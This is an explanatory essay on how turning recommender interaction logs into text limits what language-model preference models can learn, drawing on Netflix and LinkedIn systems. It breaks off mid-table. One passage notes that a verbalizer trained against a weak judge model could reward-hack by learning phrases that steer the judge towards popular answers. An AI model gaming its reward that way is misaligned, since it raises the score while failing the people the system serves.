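# How turning interaction logs into text limits what a preference model can learn

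## What happens when a behaviour log becomes text

A recommender system is software that chooses the few films, jobs or products a particular person is likely to want from a catalogue too large to browse. Most recommenders learn this from behaviour. Each time somebody presses play, buys something or gives a thumbs down, the service adds an entry to an *interaction log*. Each entry, called an *event*, records one action as a set of fields rather than sentences. *From Logs to Language* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a recommendation paper written largely at Netflix, lists a timestamp, an item identifier, a type of engagement (play, thumb up, add to list) and a viewing duration. An action that a system treats as evidence of interest is an *engagement signal*.

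A *preference model* is any model that predicts or scores what a person would choose or want. One example is the ranker inside a recommender. Another is a simulated user, which is a language model told to act as a particular person so that engineers can test another system on it. A third is a personalised reward model, which scores an assistant's answers by how well they would suit one user. Many newer preference models are language models, which are programs trained on enormous amounts of writing to continue a text, and their usual input is text.

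The interaction log therefore needs a *verbalizer*, which turns it into the text a language model reads. The verbalizer can be a few lines of code that copy fields into a fixed pattern (a *template*), or a second language model. *GenRec* (Li, Houthooft and colleagues, 2026), which describes a Netflix ranker built on a language model, defines the verbalizer as a function, x = V(H, M, τ). V takes the viewer's history H, the item descriptions M and the context τ (such as device and time of day), and returns one string of text x. The ranker scores the whole catalogue from x, so it can't use anything about a viewer that V leaves out.

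### Two viewers

An invented example makes this concrete. On a Friday evening Ana opens a documentary, stops it after six minutes and gives a reality show a thumbs down. The home screen then starts a thriller by itself. She lets it run, and four episodes play one after another until past midnight. Ben watches the same four episodes on the same evening, but he picks each one himself, with a short break in between, and does nothing else. A verbalizer that copies every field would produce this for Ana:

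```
20261113, Friday, 9:58 PM, The Peat Cutters, Play, Start: selected, Duration: 6 min
20261113, Friday, 10:05 PM, Villa Rivals, Thumb Down
20261113, Friday, 10:07 PM, Night Ferry E1, Play, Start: autoplay, Duration: 48 min
20261113, Friday, 10:55 PM, Night Ferry E2, Play, Start: autoplay, Duration: 48 min
20261113, Friday, 11:43 PM, Night Ferry E3, Play, Start: autoplay, Duration: 48 min
20261114, Saturday, 12:31 AM, Night Ferry E4, Play, Start: autoplay, Duration: 48 min
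```

and this for Ben:

```
20261113, Friday, 10:02 PM, Night Ferry E1, Play, Start: selected, Duration: 48 min
20261113, Friday, 10:52 PM, Night Ferry E2, Play, Start: selected, Duration: 48 min
20261113, Friday, 11:44 PM, Night Ferry E3, Play, Start: selected, Duration: 48 min
20261114, Saturday, 12:35 AM, Night Ferry E4, Play, Start: selected, Duration: 48 min
```

The pattern follows Shi and colleagues' example template, except that theirs includes an item number and has no field for how a play started. The resulting text is clumsy, but the two evenings are easy to tell apart.

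### From item numbers to sentences

Earlier sequence models such as SASRec and BERT4Rec did not need a verbalizer. They treated a history as a string of item identifiers and learned to guess the next one, so all they could learn about an item came from which other items appeared with it in people's histories. In *Recommendation as Language Processing (RLP)*, Geng, Liu and colleagues (2022) proposed P5, which used templates to turn interactions, product descriptions and reviews into sentences, and trained one language model on five families of tasks at once. P5's prompts were in English but still referred to users and items by number. A typical one asked what star rating user_23 would give item_7391. The tokenizer, which cuts text into pieces for the model, split "item_7391" into four fragments, so Geng and colleagues had to add a signal to mark the fragments as one word. P5 still beat the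 sequence models at guessing the next item on most measures. Four years later, GenRec's text contains titles, genres and synopses, and the system replaces a ranker that used thousands of hand-made features. Li and colleagues describe this as a change from feature engineering to "context engineering", by which they mean deciding what goes into the text and how to phrase it.

### What a verbalizer does

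That work comes down to four operations. A verbalizer selects events, names them, adds information from outside the log, and summarises.

Selection comes first because histories are long and text costs money to process. The verbalizer's *selection rule* determines which events to keep, drop or merge. GenRec keeps long plays and thumbs-up events in full and omits very short plays and noisy clicks. *APeB* (2026), a benchmark of how well language-model agents personalise, uses a more explicit rule for its shopping histories. It keeps at most 60 records, ranking orders first, then items put in the cart, likes and views, with longer dwell time breaking ties. The *OneReason Technical Report* (2026) prompts a language model to search a user's timeline for chains in which one event led to another. The model may return at most three chains per user, under the standard "better to miss than to include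 noise", and must return an empty list if the log holds only "trivial daily consumption or random clicks". These rules are sensible ways to save space, but they also fix in advance what counts as noise. A rule based on duration treats Ana's six minutes with the documentary the same way whether they were an accidental click or the clearest opinion she gave all evening.

Putting a logged action into words can change its meaning. P5's templates include a question about whether a user likes or dislikes an item, so they translate four and five stars as "like" and one to three as "dislike". A user who gave a film three stars and thought it was fine is therefore described as disliking it. The templates for Amazon data call the user's list of items a "purchase history", although the dataset consists of ratings and reviews. In an illustrative record from Shi and colleagues, a viewer has given *Stranger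 Things* one thumbs up. Their smaller verbalizer renders this as "a strong positive rating", and their larger one as a "strong preference signal" and an "enthusiastic rating". The verbalizers added these adjectives, since a thumbs up doesn't record how much the viewer liked the show.

Rewriting a record as text can also add information. The same record contains the year 2016 and the plot tags "nostalgic" and "supernatural", but the rewritten version calls the series "sci-fi horror", a genre that appears nowhere in the record. Added information usually comes from a catalogue and is useful. Li and colleagues, for example, attach fuller descriptions to new releases, which neither the language model nor the viewing data covers well yet.

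Summarising replaces several events with one statement. GenRec compresses a binge into a single mention and shrinks older history to a brief note on interests. Further summarising produces a *text profile*, a short written summary of a person's tastes or aims. *KVUse* (2026), which describes a memory system for recommenders, prompts a language model to write one paragraph of 150 to 300 words beginning "This user". The model works from the previous profile and the latest items, so each profile after the first is partly a summary of a summary. The prompt also tells the model not to mention the passage of time, so a taste from last week and one from two years ago appear in the same tense.

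In practice the operations blur. "Enjoys thrillers" selects, names, adds a genre and summarises in two words.

Now apply a selection rule to the two viewers. It drops plays shorter than ten minutes, drops dislikes, and merges consecutive episodes. (GenRec's rules resemble this one on short plays and binges; the part about dislikes belongs to the example.) Ana's log becomes:

```
Friday night: watched 4 episodes of Night Ferry (crime thriller).
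```

Ben's log becomes the same line. A one-line profile of either user might read "This user enjoys dark crime thrillers and likes to watch several episodes in one sitting". That is a fair description of Ben, but "enjoys" is a guess in Ana's case.

### The limit

A *collision* occurs when a verbalizer turns two different histories into the same text. A model that receives only the text must then make the same prediction for both people. If V(Ana) = V(Ben), then f(V(Ana)) = f(V(Ben)) for every function f, and a language model with fixed weights is such a function. If the model samples its answers at random, both people have the same probability of getting each answer. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (Chedid, 2026) uses this to test whether a summary has failed. If two inputs share a summary but have different true outcome probabilities, no predictor that sees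 only the summary can be right about both. The argument does not depend on the model's size, so a better model does not solve the problem.

Converting a log to text loses information even without a second user like Ben whose log produces the same text. Two people with a hundred events each will hardly ever have identical texts. But if every "autoplay" in Ana's log were changed to "selected", the rule above would still produce the same line, so a model reading the text cannot distinguish her actual history from one in which she chose every episode.

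The general statement is the *data processing inequality*. Mutual information, written I(Y; X), measures how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y, on average. If Y is the outcome to predict and the verbalizer produces the text from the log, then

I(Y; text) ≤ I(Y; log).

Rewriting the log as text can preserve or lose information about Y, but it cannot add any. Györfi, Linder and Walk (2023) state in *Lossless Transformations and Excess Risk Bounds in Statistical Inference* that, however wrong predictions are penalised, the best possible predictor using transformed data does no better than the best one using the original data.

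Verbalizers do add outside information, but the inequality still holds because it compares the text with everything that went into it. If a verbalizer consults a catalogue or a popularity chart, that source belongs on the right-hand side, next to the log. This changes nothing for Ana and Ben, because the catalogue entry for *Night Ferry* is the same whoever watched it.

The two sides are equal when the text is *sufficient for the target*, meaning it keeps everything in the log that helps predict that outcome. In symbols, P(Y | log) = P(Y | text). Györfi and colleagues prove that this condition holds exactly when the best predictions from the text are as good as the best predictions from the log for every choice of penalty.

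A sufficient text can be very short. Chedid's example has two biased coins, one landing on A 80% of the time and the other 20%. Somebody picks a coin at random and keeps tossing it. After the sequence AAB, the first coin is four times as likely as the second, so the chance that the next toss gives A is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. ABA and BAA give the same probability, because the order of the tosses doesn't matter. The count of As minus the count of Bs is enough to predict the next toss, but not to tell whether the last toss was a B. Sufficiency therefore depends on the purpose, and a verbalizer that keeps everything needed for one prediction may leave out what another requires.

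Suppose the logs of 100 people contain the same line about four episodes of *Night Ferry*. If asked the next day, some of them would approve of getting more of the same.

| How the episodes started | People | Would endorse more of the same | Play the next episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen deliberately | 60 | 90% | 80% |
| Carried by autoplay | 40 | 20% | 80% |

Fifty-four of the deliberate choosers and eight of the autoplay group would endorse more. A model that cannot tell the groups apart has to make the same prediction for everyone, and the best one is 0.62. Its expected squared error is 0.62 × 0.38, or about 0.236. If the model could separate the groups, it could predict 0.9 for one and 0.2 for the other, and the error would fall to 0.6 × 0.09 + 0.4 × 0.16 = 0.118. Omitting the word "autoplay" therefore doubles the error, and the shared prediction of 0.62 is far too high for Ana's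 group and too low for Ben's.

This error is separate from ordinary modelling mistakes, which better training can correct. If the model had learned to treat playing as endorsing and predicted 0.80, its squared error would be 0.268. Training on people's actual answers would reduce that to 0.236, but no further. Chedid makes the same distinction for logarithmic loss, the standard training penalty for language models, using two equally likely contexts that have opposite outcomes (90% to 10% and 10% to 90%) but share one summary. Losing the distinction between the contexts adds 0.368 nats (a unit of information) to the loss. A slightly miscalibrated predictor adds another 0.020, which is the only part that better training can remove.

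The last column of the table shows that both groups play the next episode 80% of the time, so the shared line is sufficient for predicting next plays. A model with the autoplay field and a model without it would score the same on next plays, no matter how many plays the engineers collect, because the lost information affects only a quantity that this test does not measure.

*Do Personalized LLMs Need the Whole Conversation?* (Hayashi and Shin, 2026) reports something like this dependence on the target. Its histories are conversations with an assistant rather than clicks, but they are likewise shortened before a model uses them. On 180 synthetic questions, GPT-5.6-terra and Claude Opus 5.5 had to pick which of four replies best suited the user. With the full history, about 157,000 characters on average, they were right 43.3% and 54.4% of the time, respectively. With only the sentences most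 similar to the current request, about 5% of the text, they scored 40.6% and 54.4%, a difference too small to be meaningful. A summary of similar length did about as well.

The short versions failed on one kind of question, where a user had stated a preference and later asked the assistant to forget it. For both models, retrieval scored 16.7 points below the full history and the summary scored 33.3 points below it. There were only 30 questions of this type, so the gaps amount to five and ten questions and their exact sizes mean little. The cause is clear enough, though, because the short text kept the preference and could lose the request to forget it. The failure barely showed in the average over all 180 questions.

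### Why a lossy text can still help

Rewriting can only lose information, but it can still help a real model. The inequality concerns an ideal predictor, which extracts everything its input contains, and real models don't do that. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) illustrate the gap with encryption in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. An encrypted message contains the same information in Shannon's sense as its plain version, because unlimited computation could turn one into the other, but it is useless to any actual reader.

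Their measure starts from a family V of models that the predictor may use (a different V from the verbalizer above). Take the lowest average log loss that any model in the family can reach without the input, then the lowest it can reach with the input. The drop is the *usable information*:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | nothing) − H_V(Y | X).

If V contains every possible function, V-information is ordinary mutual information. If V is a realistic family, processing the input can raise V-information, and decryption raises it from almost nothing to a great deal. Xu and colleagues describe this as a violation of the data processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) describes it better, and I think most statisticians would agree. It says that processing creates no new information and only makes existing information easier to use, so the inequality is not violated.

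A verbalizer that produces short, clear text spares the model from sorting through clutter. Li and colleagues warn that very long inputs dilute a model's attention, and they cut GenRec's text from about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) to about 1,700 with negligible loss in ranking quality. Hayashi and Shin gave their two models only the snippet that revealed the relevant preference, about 1% of the history, and accuracy for both was 15.6 points higher than with the full history. The rest of the history had evidently lowered accuracy, but a working verbalizer could not count on finding that snippet, which the benchmark's annotations had marked.

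Text also lets a model use what it learned in pretraining, its general training on text before it is adapted to a task. The description "*Stranger Things*, supernatural horror" connects to a great deal of writing about the series, its genre and the people who like it, while "ID: 123456" connects to nothing. This matters most for titles that few people have watched so far, because there is little behaviour to learn from. Shi and colleagues, who trained their verbalizer on whether its text led to correct recommendations, say that bare templates do poorly partly because they lack such descriptions.

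None of this raises the limit on how well a model can predict from the merged text. Suppose a small model makes poor use of the raw lines about *Night Ferry* and predicts endorsement with a squared error of 0.25 (another invented number). Given the merged line, it reaches 0.236. That is a real improvement, but a model able to make full use of the raw lines could have reached 0.118. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the general point that usable information depends on the predictive model as well as on the representation. As models improve, the clutter in the raw lines therefore does less harm, while the harm from discarding the distinction stays the same.

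### Where the limit stops

The limit applies only to a model that receives the text and nothing else about the person. If the model also received the autoplay flag through another channel, such as a number fed in beside the sentences, it could tell Ana and Ben apart again. Asking them would work too. P5 had such a channel almost by accident, because many of its prompts contained a user number. Those prompts differed between users even when their histories were identical, so the model could associate what it learned in training with "user_23". For a user absent from the training data, the number would carry no information about their preferences.

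A model can also sometimes recover the information in a dropped field from the fields that remain. If we delete "Start: autoplay" from Ana's lines, the times still show that her episodes begin at 10:07, 10:55, 11:43 and 12:31, each at the minute the last one ended, while Ben's have gaps of two to four minutes. A capable model could work out from this who was probably choosing. Merging the four episodes into one line removes the times, so the model can no longer use them to work this out.

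Some distinctions never reach the verbalizer. The event fields that Shi and colleagues list, for example, do not include how a play began. If the player does not record this and it cannot be inferred from the times, even the full log is not enough to predict what Ana would endorse, and the logging has to be fixed first.

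## The view that a well-trained model absorbs differences in wording

An engineer writing a verbalizer has to decide whether to write "Thumb Down" or "disliked", whether the newest event comes first or last, and whether the history reads as a table or as sentences. Like most choices in writing a verbalizer, these are less drastic than merging four episodes into one line. On one view, they hardly matter, because a model trained on enough histories and outcomes learns what each expression predicts, whatever it means in ordinary English. If a verbalizer always renders a thumbs up as "a strong positive rating", the model will learn from the data how strong a preference a thumbs up indicates.

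In theory, an ideal predictor would absorb differences in wording. If verbalizers V₁ and V₂ keep the same events, and a program could convert either text into the other, then P(Y | V₁(log)) = P(Y | V₂(log)) for any outcome Y, so the best possible predictions are equally good from both. The practical question is how close training can bring a real model to this ideal.

### A history as a set of worked examples

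LinkedIn has tried this on a large scale. *360Brew* (Sanjabi and Firooz, 2025) describes a language model with 150 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) that takes members' profiles and histories as text. LinkedIn had been using separate models for its feed, job recommendations and search, many with hand-made features. 360Brew was an attempt to handle all of these tasks with one model and a written description of each task.

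Write m for a member's profile, e for an item such as a job or post, and i for what the member did with it. The model learns to approximate the joint distribution

P(m, (e₁, i₁), (e₂, i₂), …, (e_T, i_T)),

which is the probability of a whole profile and history occurring together. A model that knows this distribution can also answer narrower questions, such as how likely a member is to apply for a particular job given everything that came before. Behdin, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient AI in Practice*, a follow-up from LinkedIn on making the model smaller, write the question as

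P(i_t, i_{t+1}, … | task instruction, m, (e₁, i₁), …, (e_{t−1}, i_{t−1}), e_t, e_{t+1}, …).

The prompt follows the same order: an instruction, the member's profile, past items with the member's response to each, and finally a new item with a question about it. The model answers with a single token, whose probability becomes the ranking score.

The best argument for this view is *in-context learning*, the ability of language models to pick up a task from examples in the prompt without any change to their weights. Each past item with its response serves as a solved example of the question at the end, so the history helps define the labels. If a member has dismissed five jobs with long commutes, the history indicates what "dismissed" means in her case. If the verbalizer printed "Q7" instead, a good enough in-context learner would still associate Q7 with long commutes.

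### Training the wording away

Sanjabi and Firooz report that before post-training (the later stages of training, which adapt a model to its intended use), 360Brew's predictions depended on how the action labels were worded and on the order of the history. So training a very large model on a great deal of text was not enough to make it absorb these differences.

As a remedy, the team varied the templates, orderings and phrasings of the data during training, then fine-tuned the model on different selections of history and different action labels. This should work because log loss is convex, so giving different probabilities for equivalent texts is always worse on average than giving the mean of those probabilities each time. Suppose a member did apply for a job, and the model gives this a probability of 0.7 under one phrasing of her history and 0.5 under another. Its average log loss is (0.357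 + 0.693) / 2 = 0.525, but it would have been 0.511 if the model had given 0.6 both times. If she had not applied, the average loss would have been 0.949 with the differing probabilities and 0.916 with 0.6 both times. Training that pairs the same histories with many phrasings therefore pushes the model towards ignoring the phrasing.

Training pushes a model to ignore only the kinds of variation in wording that the training data contains. If a verbalizer written two years later uses labels unlike any of the earlier ones, the model's predictions may depend somewhat on wording again.

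Order is a harder case, because it is partly presentation and partly evidence. Listing the newest event first or last is presentation, as long as the text makes clear which it is. But the order in which a member applied for nursing and teaching jobs is evidence about what she wants now. A model trained to give the same answer however a history is shuffled would ignore that evidence, even though the text included it. Engineers therefore have to decide which differences are only presentation before they train a model to ignore them.

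### What the tests found

In offline tests on more than 30 prediction tasks, 360Brew performed about as well as or better than LinkedIn's production models, without separate fine-tuning for each task. Three of the more specific findings are relevant to whether a well-trained model absorbs differences in wording.

The first concerns tasks the model had never seen. In a conference talk also called *360Brew*, Firooz and Sanjabi (2025) presented four tasks from parts of LinkedIn whose data the team had kept out of training. The model matched or beat some of the production models, which had been trained on those tasks. This is the best evidence for the view. A new part of the site has new kinds of items and new actions users can take on them, so a model that had only memorised the phrases in its training templates should have done badly.

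360Brew also did well for members with little history. The talk compares groups such as members with fewer than five interactions and members with fewer than 100, and 360Brew's lead over the production models widened as the number of interactions fell. Sanjabi credits the general knowledge that a language model brings to a profile or a job description. That is plausible, but the result is little evidence of whether the model can make up for a poor verbalizer, because a selection rule has almost nothing to drop from a log of only four events.

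Accuracy rose as the prompt included more of a member's history, then fell at the greatest lengths. Sanjabi attributes the fall to the model generalising poorly to such long inputs, not to the extra history being less informative. Newer models handle long inputs better, so their accuracy would probably start to fall only at greater lengths.

All of these results are offline: the team scored the model against logged behaviour. The logs record how members responded to what an earlier ranker showed them, which may differ from how they would respond to what 360Brew would show them. The results are also mostly relative. A gain over a production model shows that the new model predicts better, but not how much better a model could predict with the entire log.

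LinkedIn's later reports are mainly about efficiency. The full model is too slow for live use, so the team distilled it into smaller models trained to reproduce its probabilities. Behdin and colleagues measure the loss in AUC, the chance that a model scores a random positive example above a random negative one. A distilled model with 8 billion parameters lost 0.06% relative to the original, and one with 3 billion lost 0.15%. When the same two small models were fine-tuned in the ordinary way, they lost 0.62% and 1.21%. In the talk, Sanjabi says the team had hoped to do without the large model, but training a small one directly did not work as well.

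A model a small fraction of the size can therefore have much of the large model's skill at reading these prompts, which supports the view. But both models receive the same kind of text, so comparing them cannot reveal what that text lacks.

Behdin and colleagues ran the small versions in an A/B test, a live comparison on randomly divided users, but do not report how members responded. Elsewhere at LinkedIn, *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (Hertel, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that an all-text ranker looked promising offline but never beat the feed's production model online. The 360Brew preprint now carries a withdrawal notice related to licensing.

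### What every phrasing has in common

Sanjabi and Firooz illustrate their method with a toy prompt about job recommendations that uses four terms for what a member did with a past job: applied, viewed, dismissed, or did not interact. Training on varied wording can teach a model that "viewed", "opened" and "looked at" mean the same thing, but every version of the prompt still has only four categories. "Viewed" covers both a glance and ten minutes of careful reading, and "did not interact" covers both a job the member rejected on sight and one she meant to come back to.

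The toy prompt also tells the model to give 30% weight to the match between profile and job, and 70% to past activity. A language model probably does not calculate this weighting, and after training on real outcomes it may well use whatever balance predicts best. If it does follow the instruction, though, the weights matter a great deal for someone like a nurse who has just retrained as a teacher. Her profile matches jobs in schools, but her years of past applications were to hospitals, and rewording the instruction would not change the 70% weight on those applications.

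Other decisions are made before there is any text to rephrase. An *impression* is a record that the service displayed an item, whether or not the member reacted. The 360Brew team keeps only a sample of impressions because it considers them uninformative. Most single impressions probably are, since people scroll past posts for many reasons, and keeping them all would fill the prompt. But a run of impressions can be informative. Suppose a member has scrolled past twelve posts by the same recruiter, and the sample keeps each impression with a probability of one in ten (both numbers are invented). There is a 28% chance that none of the twelve reaches the text and a 38% chance that exactly one does. The text shows repetition only in the remaining 34% of cases.

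The team's own evaluation counts against a strong form of the view. Sanjabi and Firooz change the selection of history from task to task because doing so improves the results. Their fine-tuning had already exposed the model to different selections, so if training had made the choice immaterial, changing it would not have helped. It probably helps because tasks need different evidence. An application from eight months ago may be very useful for predicting which job a member will apply for next, but of little use for predicting which post she will read this morning.

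The choice of which past items to include also depends on constraints unrelated to what members want. Firooz and Sanjabi say in their talk that the team tried retrieving the past items most similar to the current query, listing items in chronological order, and giving older events less weight. Chronological order was good enough for most applications, which Firooz attributes to the value of recent activity in recommendation. It also reduces computation. When LinkedIn ranks hundreds of candidates for one member, it can process her profile and history once and reuse the result for every candidate. Choosing a new history for each candidate would lose that saving. Firooz says one of the biggest challenges was deciding how many positive and negative examples to include, which he describes as an ordinary engineering problem that had moved into the prompt.

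An invented job-seeker shows what these decisions mean for a model trained on many phrasings. Here are three versions of her history:

```
Applied: intensive care nurse, Leeds. Viewed: school nurse, York.

The member sent an application for an intensive care post in Leeds
and looked at a school nursing post in York.

school nurse (York) -> opened | intensive care nurse (Leeds) -> applied
```

According to the log, she opened the York post on four days, began the application form and stopped at the third page. The selection rule kept one view and dropped the rest. A model trained on all three versions may correctly learn to treat them as equivalent, but none of them mentions the form.

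Training on many phrasings of the same log can remove a model's dependence on wording, but it cannot restore an event that every version omits. Because of the data processing inequality, this is true even if the model reads all the versions side by side.

A defender of the view can reply that the selection rule is temporary, since prompts keep getting longer and 360Brew did better with more history, up to a point. A verbalizer that copied the whole log would leave only wording to argue about, and this may already be the case for a member with a short log. For an active member, copying the whole log takes a lot of computation. Firooz describes recommendation systems that handle tens of thousands of queries per second and must answer within about half a second. Behdin and colleagues tested prompts of 16,000 and 32,000 tokens and found the longer ones significantly slower. In the feed experiments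 that Hertel and colleagues describe, a single post took hundreds of tokens, so even a 32,000-token prompt would hold only around a hundred posts.

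## The view that the description should be tuned for prediction

When a prompt has room for only a hundred posts, somebody has to choose which ones to include, even if the model was trained on varied phrasing. Recommendation engineers already make similar choices for traditional rankers. A traditional ranker takes as input a *feature vector*, a list of numbers calculated from the log, such as the share of a viewer's evening plays that were thrillers. To test a new number, an engineer trains the ranker with and without it, and keeps it if the predictions improve. Li and colleagues write that in a system like GenRec the prompt "becomes the new feature vector". Taken literally, this means that the text is an input like any other, and that engineers should use the same test when they design it or train a model to write it.

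On this view, a history has no single correct description. The engineers would print four episodes of *Night Ferry* as four lines, as one line, or not at all, depending on which helps the ranker most. The view therefore covers the selection rule, which the argument about absorbing wording did not. If a rule drops something useful, predictions should get worse, and the engineers can then change the rule.

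### Tuning by hand

Netflix's engineers wrote GenRec's selection rules themselves, including those that drop very short plays and merge binges. Li and colleagues justify the omissions by saying that a low-signal event adds little to ranking quality for the tokens it takes up.

The team measured ranking quality by *mean reciprocal rank* (MRR). A list scores 1 if the title the member went on to watch is first, 1/2 if it is second, and 1/10 if it is tenth. MRR is the average score over many lists. After applying the rules for dropping and merging events, the team varied how many of the remaining events went into the prompt and plotted MRR against that number. The curve rose and then levelled off, and they looked for the bend, beyond which adding more history improved MRR too little to justify the longer prompt. Finally, they tried different amounts of detail for each event, simpler wording,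 and prompts without worked examples.

This let the team cut the prompt to about a third of its original length with hardly any loss in MRR. Serving the model then cost about a third as much, since the cost is roughly proportional to the length of the text. A service with hundreds of millions of members might not be able to afford a language model without a saving like that.

The finished ranker also outperformed the one it was meant to replace, which Netflix had refined over many years. Offline, its MRR was about 1.6% higher, although its final training stage used about one-fortieth as many labelled examples. Netflix then compared the two live for four weeks on about 10% of its traffic. GenRec improved both short-term and long-term measures by statistically significant amounts, including a gain of 0.006% on what Li and colleagues call their core online metric. As a hypothetical example,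 if that metric counted members who came back each month, and 300 million did, the gain would be 18,000 people.

These results are good evidence that a short, selective text can compete with thousands of hand-made features, but weaker evidence about the verbalizer itself, because the two systems also differ in almost everything else. For instance, the figure of 40 times fewer examples counts only the final stage of training. Netflix had already trained the underlying language model on its own catalogue and viewing data, which improved offline ranking by 10 to 20% compared with starting from an off-the-shelf model.

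The search for a history length was also limited, because it began after the rules had removed the short plays. It showed how many of the surviving events were worth printing, but not whether the rules had kept the right kinds. The comparison of the long prompt with the short one used an average over members. An omission that matters a great deal to a few people, or to an outcome other than the next title, could leave that average almost unchanged, as happened with the requests to forget in Hayashi and Shin's test.

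### Training a model to write the text

Hand tuning can compare only the versions somebody thinks to try. Alternatively, a language model can write the description and be trained on how useful its descriptions turn out to be. Two years before GenRec, Wu, Ning and colleagues at Google (2024) did this in *RLPF*. They trained a small model to summarise 50 of a person's past activities, such as films watched or places reviewed. A larger model, whose weights stayed fixed, read each summary and tried to pick the person's next activity from four options. The small model earned a reward when the larger model was right. On average, its summaries led to 12.4% better predictions than the full list of activities, at about a quarter of the length. LinkedIn also trains a model to write summaries of its members.

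Shi and colleagues applied the idea to Netflix viewing histories. Their system has two language models. The verbalizer reads the log and writes a text, and a preference model that they call the Reasoner reads the text and picks a title. If H is a member's history, C a set of candidate titles and y* the one the member chose, the aim is to find verbalizer settings θ that maximise

E[ 1{ Reasoner(φ_θ(H), C) = y* } ].

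Here φ_θ(H) is the text, and the expression in braces is 1 for a correct pick and 0 for a wrong one, so the whole quantity is the share of correct picks. It does not measure whether the text describes the history fairly.

Shi and colleagues built two versions of the verbalizer. The more restricted one decides whether to keep each event and whether to add catalogue information to it, and ordinary code carries out the decisions. For Ana's six-minute documentary, the output might be "keep, don't enrich", and the original line would go into the prompt unaltered. This version can drop an event but can't merge events or change their wording. The other version rewrites the whole history freely. It learned to write things like "watched 5 episodes of X" and to add statements about a member's interests.

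Nobody can write down the ideal text for a history, so the verbalizer has no examples to copy. It learns by trial and error instead, through an algorithm called *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO). For each history, the verbalizer writes several different texts. A fixed, more capable commercial model acts as the judge: it reads each text and picks one of the candidates. A text earns a reward of 1 if the pick is correct and 0 if it is not. The algorithm then compares each text with the others written from the same history, using the formula

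Âᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / (std(r) + ε),

where rᵢ is the reward of text i, the mean and standard deviation are those of the group, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The result, Âᵢ, is the text's *advantage*. Training makes the word choices in texts with a positive advantage more likely and those in texts with a negative advantage less likely. Two safeguards limit how far one update can move the model and how far the model can drift from its starting point.

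Suppose the verbalizer writes eight texts from one history and the judge picks correctly from two of them. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the two successful texts each get an advantage of about 1.73 and the other six each get about −0.58. If the judge picks correctly from all eight texts or from none, every advantage is zero and the verbalizer learns nothing from that history.

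The reward determines which details the verbalizer keeps. Suppose some of the texts about Ana mention autoplay and others do not. If the judge picks the same title either way, all the texts get the same reward, and training does not favor those that mention autoplay. The verbalizer will learn to mention it only if doing so changes the judge's pick from wrong to right more often than from right to wrong.

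There is also some pressure to leave details out, because Shi and colleagues add a reward for length. The combined reward is

r = 0.9 × r_accuracy + 0.1 × r_length,

and the length part is highest when the text is within a target range, for example 30 to 70% of the length of the log. Without it, they found, the texts became either too compressed or too wordy. A tenth of the reward seems little, but the advantage formula can magnify it. If the judge is right about all eight texts, and four get the full length reward while four get none, the combined rewards are 1.0 and 0.9. Dividing by the standard deviation turns this small difference into advantages of +1 and −1. So on histories that the judge finds easy (or hopeless), length is all that the verbalizer learns about. A text that copies the whole log falls outside the range and has to lose something.

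The choice of judge is meant to guard against *reward hacking*, which means raising the training score without serving its purpose. A verbalizer trained against a weak model might learn phrases that push that model towards popular answers. Shi and colleagues expected a stronger judge to be harder to exploit, and report that it led to texts that worked better with other models. Wu and colleagues relied on a penalty for drifting too far from the original summariser.

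The second stage begins once the verbalizer is trained and its weights are fixed. The verbalizer writes one text per history, and the Reasoner, which is the preference model, trains on these texts with a reward of +1 for a correct pick and −1 for a wrong one. The Reasoner learns what the verbalizer's expressions predict, much as LinkedIn's model learned the meaning of its action labels.

### What the rewriting gained

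The test used logs from three months of viewing. Each case had up to 100 recent interactions and ten candidate titles, one of which the member had gone on to choose. Shi and colleagues counted how often the system's first choice was correct, looking only at titles the member had not watched before. They report the results relative to a plain template read by a model without special training:

| Text | Preference model | Gain in correct first choices |
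|---|---|---|
| Rewritten by an untrained verbalizer | Not trained for the task | 5.3% |
| Events kept or enriched by a trained verbalizer | Not trained for the task | 10.7% |
| Rewritten by a trained verbalizer | Not trained for the task | 12.5% |
| Plain template | Trained | 42.8% |
| Rewritten by a trained verbalizer | Trained | 92.9% |

The headline figure of 92.9% combines the effects of two trained models. The gain from rewriting once the preference model has been trained is the ratio of the last two rows, 1.929 / 1.428 = 1.35, or about 35% more correct choices. This large gain is the best evidence for the view. It also counts against the idea that training on outcomes makes the form of the text unimportant, since the model trained on template text had the chance to learn what the templates meant and still did much worse.

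The source of the 35% gain is less clear. The combined system uses two language models instead of the baseline's one, so it does more computation for each prediction, and its verbalizer can add information about a series from its pretraining. The comparison also lacks a preference model trained on texts from the *untrained* verbalizer. If such a model had gained 30%, any fluent rewriting would produce most of the benefit, and reinforcement learning would have added little.

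With an untrained preference model, the free rewrite gains 12.5% and the restricted version 10.7%, so the free rewrite produces about 1.6% more correct choices. That advantage seems small, though Shi and colleagues describe the free rewrite as substantially better. An engineer might reasonably give up that much accuracy to use the restricted version, because it cannot put a misleading adjective into anyone's history. However, only the free rewrite went on to the second stage, and the gap might have widened there if both had.

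Shi and colleagues report a 92.9% relative gain over the template baseline but leave out absolute accuracy. Their table is consistent with the full system being right 19% of the time, if the baseline did no better than guessing at random among ten titles (10%), or about 90% of the time, if the baseline was right 47% of the time. They posted the first version of the paper in February 2026 as a work in progress, with a title ending in "in Production". In a later version, they changed the ending to "at Industry Scale" and named Netflix as the source of the data, but the headline gain did not change.

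Results on public data with absolute scores are more mixed. In *Bridging Textual Profiles and Latent User Embeddings for Personalization*, Tan, Zhai and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to write text profiles from Amazon and Google reviews. The preference model is an *embedding model*, which turns a text into a list of numbers and ranks items by how close their numbers are to the profile's. It had to find the next item among 100 candidates. The score, NDCG@10, is 1 when the right item comes first, 0.5 when it comes third, and 0 when it is outside the top ten.

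With a fixed embedding model, adding the learned profile to a list of the last ten interactions raised the average score over five datasets from 0.120 to 0.221. With an embedding model trained on the same kind of data, adding the profile raised the score only from 0.309 to 0.330. A profile from an untrained writer reached 0.312. BERT4Rec, the older model that uses item identifiers instead of text, reached 0.328.

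| Input to the embedding model | Fixed model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Last ten interactions | 0.120 | 0.309 |
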